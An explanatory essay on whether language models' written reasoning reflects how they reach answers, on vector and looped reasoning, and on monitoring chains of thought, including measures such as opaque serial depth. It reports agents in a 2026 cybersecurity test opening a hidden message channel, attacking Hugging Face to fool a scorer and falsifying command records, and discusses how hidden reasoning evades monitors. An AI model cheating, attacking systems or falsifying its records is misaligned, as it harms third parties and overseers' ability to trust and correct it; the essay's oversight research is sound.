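Written reasoning can omit something that decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the text gave different grounds for the answer. Wang cites a similar study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned influential hints more often than ordinary models did, but still far from always.

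The written text can also be misleading about when a model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study cited by Baherwani and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues could decode a model's final answer from its hidden states well before a monitor reading the text could identify it. Some of the text after that point may only present an answer the model has already reached, although a model can also lean towards an answer early and use its later working to check it.

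Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects to describing this text as thought. In the 2025 position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, he and his colleagues argue that intermediate text looks like human working because models learn to imitate its style, and that the resemblance is not evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Their group trained small transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm before solving a maze. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on the right steps, and sometimes better.

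This is a strong argument against inferring the meaning of intermediate tokens from their appearance. It doesn't show that the tokens have no effect, because models trained to write them did better than models trained only on solutions. The evidence also comes from small models that had never learned English. Testing whether a large language model's sentences influence its answers through their ordinary meaning requires experiments that edit the sentences.

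### Where the text is needed

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered a model's written reasoning and then asked for the answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with filler. On some tasks the model relied heavily on the text, and a mistake in it often changed the answer. On others it mostly ignored the text. Filler didn't reproduce the benefit of written reasoning, which is evidence against the explanation that the added text helps only by allowing extra computation. Rewording didn't remove the benefit, which is evidence against a secret code in the choice of words. The model was far weaker than current ones, but few later studies test all three explanations (the stated reasoning, extra computation and a secret code) so directly.

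Gurnee and colleagues found a similar dependence by altering the model's hidden states. They removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but in the strongest version of the test its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to hold the intermediate results in its hidden states, which would mean that the text had taken over part of the reasoning.

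Baherwani and colleagues tried to train away a model's dependence on its written reasoning. They gave Qwen3-235B two maths questions at a time and rewarded it for writing less about the second relative to the first. The model padded its text about the first question, rather than working on the second silently or hiding that work in the first section. Deleting the text about the second question still lowered the model's accuracy on that question, while deleting the padded text did not.

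Some systems are designed so that the answer has to come from the written text. Wang describes programs in which the model translates a problem into formal statements and a separate solver derives the answer from them. A wrong statement leads to a wrong answer, whatever the hidden states contained. In ordinary use, nothing forces the answer to follow from the text, and any need for the text comes from the difficulty of the task, as with the four-step questions in Greenblatt's tests.

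A model can therefore leave the professor's hint out of its chain of thought and still need every line of arithmetic it writes there. The hint studies show that a chain of thought is an incomplete record, and the editing experiments show that on some tasks the model also uses it to reach the answer.

### Do models trained to reason in vectors use them as steps?

Coconut and CODI replace the written steps with vectors, but a vector may not correspond to a single step. Hao and colleagues propose that one vector can represent several possible next steps, an idea known as superposition.

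The simplest way to attempt this, Soft Thinking, needs no training. If a model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, its next input is a blend of the two words' vectors in those proportions. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that the blend nearly always led to the same next prediction as the likelier word alone. Traces of both words were visible in the first two or three layers, after which the likelier one dominated. On eight benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 72.1% with Soft Thinking and 78.5% with ordinary sampled words.

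Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach trace this to the way models learn in *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). They fed equal blends of several words into Pythia, a small model whose developers released copies from different stages of training. An untrained copy stayed uncertain until the last layer. With more training, the last layers increasingly settled on a single word, because next-token prediction rewards this. The blends that Soft Thinking produces also contain little worth preserving, since most are already close to a single word and the remaining uncertainty is often about punctuation or prepositions.

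They then tested Coconut on ProsQA, the logic puzzle about invented categories, by taking the vectors away from trained models:

| Model | Accuracy with vectors | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

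The fine-tuned models had already learned from ordinary text and hardly needed the vectors. When the researchers decoded GPT-2's vectors, the final answer dominated from the start, as if the model had solved the puzzle while reading it and then carried the answer forward. In a GPT-2 that wrote its steps in words, the correct next step came first, and the final answer dominated only at the end. Coconut's vectors could thus be decoded but were almost useless, which explains why pause tokens did nearly as well in the original tests.

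The models trained from scratch behaved as Coconut's designers had hoped. At each vector, the correct next item was the most likely, while the wrong branches kept some probability. But the large drops in the table may exaggerate how much the vectors contribute, because these models learned to name the first item on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. A model with no vectors may therefore be answering a different question. The benefit of the vectors also depended on the model's width. With about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0% with vectors and 30.9% without them, averaged over three runs. A narrow 12-layer model scored 72.4% with vectors and 70.0% without them, so they helped it little even though it was also trained from scratch.

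CODI does better on the causal standard. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, define four properties that a vector should have if it is to replace written reasoning. Causality means that the model continues in the same way whether it has the text or the vectors. Minimality means that the vectors keep only what the output needs. Separability means that different outputs have distinguishable vectors, and stability that the vectors reflect the spread of possible answers and not the wording of one of them. To score causality, they compare the model's predictions for the end of its output in two conditions:

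recovered reasoning = 1 − (error with the vectors) / (error with nothing in place of the text)

A score of 1 means that the vectors replace the text perfectly. The vectors also had to outperform random numbers and, more tellingly, vectors from a different question. On school maths, CODI and a close relative, SIM-CoT, passed this test and met every other standard except minimality. A third trained method, CoLaR, failed on both minimality and causality. Soft Thinking and two other methods that need no training failed all four standards. With the trained methods, the models tended to get low-scoring questions wrong.

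None of the four properties shows whether a model computes intermediate results in order. Vectors that store a finished answer for the model to copy could pass the causality test as easily as vectors used to compute it step by step. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tests for order using problems in which every intermediate result is known. The calculation starts with the first number. Each step multiplies the current result by the next number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16, the remainder after dividing by 50.

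They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI and six vectors. On problems of this length, the intermediate result (13 in the example) was decodable from all six. To see where the model used it, they changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and restored hidden states from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the marker just before the vectors brought back the right answer every time. Restoring the first vector did so in about 80% of cases and the second in about 70%, but restoring a later vector never did. The model had worked out the intermediate result almost at once, and the later vectors held copies that did not affect the answer. The last input bypassed the vectors and went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate result.

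When the problem had one more step, both intermediate results appeared in the vectors. In problems with four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results appeared, even when there were 31 steps. Varying the number of vectors between 1 and 20 didn't produce a longer sequence of results.

The model could still do well on these longer problems because the arithmetic discards information. When any number is multiplied by 10 and then divided by 50, the remainder can only be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the inputs from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information this way. A model can therefore often ignore the early steps and work from the last few. Liang and Pan removed this shortcut by dividing by 41, a prime, so that every step keeps different earlier results distinct. Accuracy dropped sharply, and on longer problems even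 the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded from the vectors. A second task without arithmetic showed the same pattern. In this tiny transformer, the vectors worked as a full series of steps only when the series was two or three steps long, though larger or looped models may manage longer sequences.

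## Why would hidden reasoning be harder to oversee than written reasoning?

If a model writes down a harmful plan before acting on it, somebody can read the plan and step in. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring the chain of thought on this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the most serious harms that an AI system could cause would take a long plan.
2. A standard transformer can work through a long plan only by writing some of it down.
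3. What it writes means roughly what the same words would mean coming from a person.
4. Anyone who reads the text can therefore often spot a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

A model that secretly copied itself out of its developer's computers, or sabotaged work that people had trusted it with, would probably need to plan ahead and avoid detection. A standard transformer has to write out its intermediate results because it has no other way to return them to its first layer, so the text serves as its working memory. Sheffield and colleagues explain that training a model to predict human writing teaches it to use words as people do, and its own chain of thought should keep those ordinary meanings.

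Written reasoning may also be candid, because developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding the final answer without grading the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues think monitoring has a firmer basis when the model needs to write, because a tendency could disappear with further training or if the model learned that someone was reading. They don't know how much of monitoring's success so far has depended on each.

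### What loops and vectors would change

Loops weaken the claim that a long plan has to pass through text. A looped model like Huginn could work through a fairly long series of steps between one token and the next without writing any of them down. A plan that needed thousands of dependent steps would still have to pass through text, and the words would still have their ordinary meanings.

Some ways of saving memory would remove even this limit. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a model that runs up to ten loops per token but has room in its cache for the results of only five, so the sixth loop overwrites the results of the first. The next token's first loop can then read what the previous token's sixth loop stored, which means a late result can reach an early loop without being written as a word. This lets the chain of computation keep growing as the model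 writes, even if the words are meaningless filler. Huginn's developers tested a cache of this kind.

With continuous thoughts, as in Coconut and CODI, a model can also form a plan that doesn't appear in its text, and the vectors it uses may be hard to interpret. Training on human writing teaches a model to use the word "Texas" as people do, but it doesn't similarly teach the model to use vectors in a way people would understand.

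### Doubts about the argument

An agent can do serious harm without a long plan. If it controls a company's database, for example, it could delete it with a single command. Korbak and colleagues accept this and expect such cases to matter more as people give AI more important jobs. Models are also becoming able to do more in a single pass, which leaves fewer tasks that require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say many of the gravest risks probably still depend on difficult reasoning, but they call this an open question.

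Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Even when a model has to write down some of its reasoning, it may leave out the rest, which could include a harmful intention. For example, models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI released in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues reply that a monitor needs enough evidence to tell whether the model is doing something harmful, rather than a complete record of its reasoning. The text can provide that evidence without stating the intention.

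Training could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not a person can follow the reasoning, and some earlier models drifted away from readable English during this training. Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. The model could then learn to write what gets a good grade instead of what reflects how it reaches its decisions. Even grading only the answers can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out grading reasoning, since it might also make models safer. They want developers to measure how it affects monitoring and consider the results when deciding whether to release a model.

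Finally, a model's actions stay visible however it reasons. For example, a monitor can watch for a model sending stolen data to another computer. If watching actions worked well enough, losing the written reasoning would matter much less.

### How much the text adds

Guan and colleagues tested this directly, defining monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether they are harmful. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

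To score a monitor, the researchers need to know what the model really did. They used three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to detect that the change influenced the model. In one test, the researchers added a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms.
- **Process tests** use maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor looks for evidence of it.
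- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

The full set contained 13 evaluations. The basic score is:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor's score is its true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share flagged among cases with the property, and the true negative rate is the share not flagged among cases without it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves well in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the others scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Flagging runs by tossing a coin would score 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, and flagging everything would score 1 × 0 = 0.

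The score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so it allows a fair comparison between a model that cheats often and one that cheats rarely. For the same reason, a monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. A monitor that is right 99% of the time, both on runs with cheating and on runs without it, scores 0.98. If only 10 runs in 10,000 involve cheating, it will flag about 10 of those and about 100 of the others, so ten out of every eleven alarms will be false. Guan and colleagues report that false alarms have not been a big obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

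Intervention tests need a different true positive rate, because a model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that the answer is D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers, so a monitor gets full marks on this part of the score if it flags at least 71% of them. This standard is lenient, because if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the other 20% of the time, a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused and still get full marks.

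Monitors that saw only a model's actions, including its final answers, got middling scores. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better, and monitors that saw both generally did best. Guan and colleagues treat the action-only score as a baseline for what would remain if models stopped reasoning in text altogether. On that measure, moving all the reasoning into vectors would make models much harder to monitor, though the size of the loss varies by model. Monitors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, got relatively high scores from its actions and the lowest scores from its chain of thought.

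Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitorability was usually low when the chain of thought was short. In many cases, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. Looped models may be harder to monitor because a model that does more computation between words may write less of its reasoning, even if it still writes some.

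The tests also support the worry about harms that need little planning. In some tasks, all the model's tools failed or an image was missing, and the misbehavior was pretending to have done the work. Telling this lie takes almost no reasoning, and monitors missed real cases of it. On the other outcome-property tests, the only misses the researchers found seemed to come from mistakes in their own labels.

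The evidence on the effects of training was fairly reassuring at the time. Guan and colleagues followed two large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the second. When they rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its actions hard to predict, its monitorability score fell sharply. Narrower pressure lowered the score in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed the effect. OpenAI supplied all the monitors, which may have favoured its own models. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than its earlier models.

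### What investigators learned from written reasoning

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found an unauthorised way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited chains of thought.

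Hugging Face had already worked out much of what the agents did. The company, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said it used AI to help reconstruct 17,600 actions. The agents had reached datasets containing solutions to the test, so someone with only this record might conclude that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

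The written reasoning pointed to a different motive. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks. They believed, wrongly, that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. Their reasoning also showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. A developer who only protected the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

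The chains of thought were in one respect more trustworthy than the record of actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of the commands they ran, but they showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed less obvious ones. An agent with enough access can interfere with the record of its actions, so visible actions are a weaker fallback than they seem.

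The written reasoning was still hard to understand. There was so much text that the investigators relied on AI models to read most of it, and these models made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR was sometimes unsure what part of even a short passage meant. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote that reasoning in natural language had made the investigation easier, but that this may not last because future models may do almost all of their reasoning in hidden states.

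Reading the text weeks later is also different from reading it in time to prevent harm. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system wasn't running on this test, so, as Henry points out, the incident doesn't show that monitoring failed. But it doesn't show that monitoring works either, because OpenAI's claim is hypothetical and METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards.

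Noticing that one agent has written about breaking into another company is much easier than working out the aims of 1,200 agents. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes the AI analysts' mistakes on the harder task as a reason to doubt that AI models can monitor written reasoning. Küsters objects more convincingly in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misbehaviour in one run is different from having a system that raises the alarm across millions. With millions of runs, even a very accurate monitor could produce more false alarms than people can check.

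If the text had been missing, the investigators could not have examined the model's hidden states instead. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it. Henry found no mention in either organisation's report of reading the model's internal activity.

### Does the concern depend on calling it thinking?

The argument for monitoring works just as well without the word "thinking". Imagine a program searching for a route through a bank's computer network to its payment system. The bank needs to see the route before the program uses it, and it makes no difference to the bank whether finding the route counts as thinking. The argument can be put like this:

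1. Some harmful actions result from a long series of computations, each of which depends on the one before.
2. If the intermediate results are in text, people can often use them to predict the action and prevent it.
3. If the intermediate results are in vectors, people lose this ability unless they can read the vectors or recognise the harm from actions alone.

Functionalists and people who deny that language models think could both accept all of this. Philosophers call the problem epistemic opacity. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines it as the inability of a responsible person to follow the steps from a known input to a known output in time. The time condition matters because an investigator who can replay a looped model may be able to recover every hidden state afterwards, but this doesn't help someone who has to decide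 now whether to stop the model.

Calling the process thinking would add claims about why the model acted. One is that it acted with an intention. An agent that deletes a log to free up space has done something different from one that deletes it to hide a mistake, even if the command is the same. Another is that it deliberated, weighing alternatives and choosing among them. A third is that it is responsible for what it did, since people usually blame someone more for a planned harm than for an accident.

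*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, Lawfare, November 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. It uses the language of criminal law, calling the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy" and saying that AI "turned guilty" in 2026. Prosecutors investigating a human conspiracy look for messages and notes that show what each person knew and agreed to. The agents' chains of thought and messages could serve a similar purpose, but a model that reasoned in vectors would leave less of this evidence.

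Holding someone accountable doesn't necessarily require the agents to have minds. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has never simply described what is going on inside someone's head. Courts infer it from conduct, and sometimes attribute it to people or companies to assign blame and manage risk. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system as an agent without legal personality, whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable people or organisations. Even on this view, written reasoning is useful evidence because it can help show whether an agent followed, misunderstood or ignored its instructions, which bears on how to divide blame between the developer and the user.

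Such evidence is useful only if somebody keeps it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must preserve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models involved. Being able to run the model would matter even more if it reasoned in vectors, because the transcript would contain less of the reasoning.

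A chain of thought can leave out whatever decided the model's answer, so a harmless text doesn't prove harmless intentions. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety for this reason. Calling the text "thinking" can also mislead people, because it makes reading the text sound like reading the model's mind.

Lifelike text can also make a model seem to have feelings. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, and METR describes the agents as expressing great excitement. Those words are useful evidence of what the agent was about to do but much weaker evidence that it felt anything, since models learn to write from people who do get excited. The term "hidden thinking" can mislead too, because it suggests that a model is keeping a secret, when a looped model's intermediate states may contain only simple arithmetic.

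A model can plan something dangerous even if its computation doesn't count as thinking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, shared what they found and kept going for days. The company would have had the same damage to repair even if none of this was thinking.

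## How much can a model reason before it must write something down?

The argument for monitoring chains of thought assumes that a dangerous plan would usually be too long for a model to work out without writing. That depends on how much a model can do silently, and in 2026 researchers proposed two ways to measure this. Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, calculated from a model's design, on how many dependent steps it could take between one readable word and the next. The no-CoT time horizon ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) comes from tests. It is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning.

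### Steps that have to wait for one another

The number of layers is a rough guide to how long a chain of computation can be, but "layer" has no exact definition. An attention layer involves more sequential steps than a single multiplication, and it isn't obvious whether an operation that only rescales numbers should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

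A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which does one simple operation. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or it can apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that can work at the same time don't add to it. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest one:

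depth of network = smallest value, over all allowed circuits, of the longest path

A circuit is allowed only if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table of every possible input and its correct output would count as a circuit. The table would be fairly shallow but too large to build, much like the table of replies that Ned Block imagined.

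Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

first hidden layer: multiply (1) + set negatives to zero (1) = 2

second hidden layer: multiply (1) + add four numbers (2) + set negatives to zero (1) = 4

output: multiply (1) + add four numbers (2) = 3

total depth: 2 + 4 + 3 = 9

The four units in the first layer each multiply the input by their own weight at the same time, so this takes one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps because a gate can add only two at once.

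Circuit depth is a good measure for assessing the worry about hidden plans. Under widely believed but unproved assumptions, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, including planning a series of actions when outcomes are uncertain.

Measuring *opaque* serial depth, rather than just depth, requires someone to mark certain points in the computation as interpretable, meaning that people can understand what they contain. In an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation between one set of marked points and the next. For a model that reasons in text, this is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

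### From nine steps to thousands

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models that Google has published. The smallest they examined has a billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of these layers, attention reaches back over only 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four read the whole text of T tokens, so their depth rises slightly with its length. Turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end takes another 48 steps:

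22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the total is 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, has a total of 11,662 steps. It has 27 times as many parameters as the smaller model but only 2.6 times the depth.

These figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but the minimum depth can be no greater than the depth of any circuit that computes the same function. The researchers also published a program that calculates a bound in a few seconds. Its bounds for Gemma are about 28% higher than the researchers' own because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice.

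The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. This model had 91 billion parameters and used about 11 billion at a time. The bound for Gemma 3's 12-billion-parameter model was 11,268. Much of the gap comes from the number of layers, 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in the Gemma model, so it reflects the shallower designs that experts make practical more than the use of experts itself.

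### How the depth grows in other designs

How much a model can reason before it must write something down varies far more with its design than with its size. The formulas below leave out constant factors and use L for the number of layers, T for the number of tokens, D for the length of each vector and K for the number of continuous thoughts.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
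| Recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Opaque memory kept between conversations | No limit |

In a recurrent network, each step of an opaque path goes either up a layer or along to the next token, so the path's maximum length is about the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 100 layers and 100,000 tokens, that is about a thousand times the number of layers. This bound overstates the depth of linear recurrent layers such as Mamba's, because a computer can merge their updates in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

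In a continuous chain of thought, each vector requires another run through all the layers, so a thousand vectors make the computation a thousand times as deep. Memory removes the limit altogether, because a model could store vectors at the end of one conversation, read them at the start of the next, work on them further and store the result. After a year, a single stored vector could be the product of any number of steps, none of which anyone could read.

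### Who decides what counts as readable?

All of these results depend on which points in the computation count as interpretable. If someone found a reliable way to translate Coconut's vectors into words, its opaque serial depth would fall to that of a single pass, even though the model hadn't changed. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into a code people couldn't read, the model's opaque serial depth would rise by a factor of a thousand or more.

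Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether people can understand the contents of a given point in a model's computation. One is to test whether people, or AI models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's behaviour from those contents alone. The other is to look at training. If developers trained that point to imitate human writing, people should be able to understand its contents, unless other training has moved it away from human writing. Researchers can check this afterwards by rewording the text and seeing whether the model does worse. If it does, it may have relied on something in the text other than its ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also make a model do worse.

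Even a readable intermediate output shows only one moment of the computation. If one draft from a text diffusion model reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model's best guess changed but not why.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count blends of words, as in Soft Thinking, as interpretable, partly because Wu and colleagues found that models mostly follow the most likely word in the blend. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because such blends don't appear in a model's original training. For a chain of a thousand blended steps, the two classifications give lengths of opaque reasoning that differ by a factor of a thousand.

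### A rule that applies before training

Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, published in November 2026, tries to leave less to judgement. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had posted an earlier draft in September. They call it NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated", and it restarts the count at a point in the computation only under these conditions:

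- The model first learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data.

The second condition excludes Coconut's vectors, blends of words, and methods that add new tokens with no link to human language. The third rules out a workaround in which a developer trains one network to turn a vector into a long passage of English and another to turn the passage back into the vector. The computation would then pass through text at every step, but the English might serve only to encode the vector.

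The main advantage of NLS depth is that a developer can work it out from the design and the training plan before spending money on a training run, whereas nobody can test whether a model's reasoning is readable until the model exists. The drawback is that NLS depth doesn't reflect most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning gradually made a chain of thought unreadable, the NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately and want developers to measure readability separately.

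Sheffield and colleagues also decided what counts as one system. Stored vectors add to the depth, and the longest chain of them sets the total. Notes, summaries and messages between agents don't add to it if they're written in ordinary text. The researchers considered exempting memories that a model updates only once a day or once a week, since fast loops worry them more than slow ones. They decided to count them because a model that repeatedly stores and retrieves information nobody can read could carry hidden work forward indefinitely. Ordinary training also passes information from a model's outputs back into its early layers, but it doesn't count, since including it would give every model an enormous depth.

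For a standard transformer with vectors of length d and a maximum text length of S tokens, they give a rough formula. The half-brackets mean rounding up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The smallest Gemma model above has vectors of length 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their layer-by-layer count is close to that:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model, because the two papers define gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so it can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and set a negative total to zero in one step. This takes three steps under the earlier definition. A depth figure therefore means little on its own, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret design report its depth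 as a multiple of a published model's, calculated in the same way.

Using this measure, they found that no openly published model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If that number grows as the square root of training computation, as a well-known scaling rule recommends, depth grows as the eighth root of training computation. Training computation has increased about fivefold a year, so depth would grow about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. If the small Gemma model reasoned in vectors for a thousand steps, its depth would immediately reach almost two million.

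### Depth that does no reasoning

A high bound doesn't show that a model reasons for that many steps. The clearest example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest models that Sheffield and colleagues examined. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But these steps can't amount to planning, because the procedure handles so few numbers and has no trained parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and would like a future version to give less weight to long chains of trivial operations.

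Models trained to reason in vectors can also fail to use their full depth. For example, the later vectors in Liang and Pan's small CODI model only held copies of a result the model already had.

Depth is also counted in very small steps. One addition counts as a step, while a step a person would recognise, such as recalling the capital of Texas, may take a model several layers and hundreds of additions and multiplications in sequence. In Greenblatt's tests, every model was at or near chance on questions with four steps of the larger kind, even though models like these have depths in the thousands. Depth is more useful for ruling tasks out, because a model has to write something down if a task needs more dependent operations than its design allows in one pass.

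### How long would it take a person?

The other approach is to stop models from writing and see what they can still do. Gould, Ward and colleagues did this in *Think Fast* (June 2026), using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects including school exams, competition maths, programming, puzzles and sabotage detection. In most benchmarks, the model must answer in a single token, so it gets one forward pass after reading the question. In a few, it writes a longer answer, such as a program, which gives it more passes.

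Each question comes with an estimate of how long a person would need to answer it. The researchers adjust the model's scores for lucky guesses and then fit a curve that relates success to human time. The figures they report match this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the question, k is how sharply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the horizon, where the chance of success is 50%, because when t equals h the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1). Every benchmark has the same weight, so that a set with 5,250 questions doesn't outweigh one with 25. The uncertainty is estimated by repeating the fit thousands of times on random selections of the data, and varying the human times too, because they are only estimates.

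For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% range from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about once a year. Based on data up to April 2026, the median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the researchers expected them to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The range for GPT-5.5 is wide because a model's horizon varies greatly between kinds of task. A person might need ten minutes for either a sudoku or a school physics question, but a model may have learned most of the physics answer in training and still have to work out the sudoku. An average across such tasks may describe few of them well.

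### When the tests became too easy

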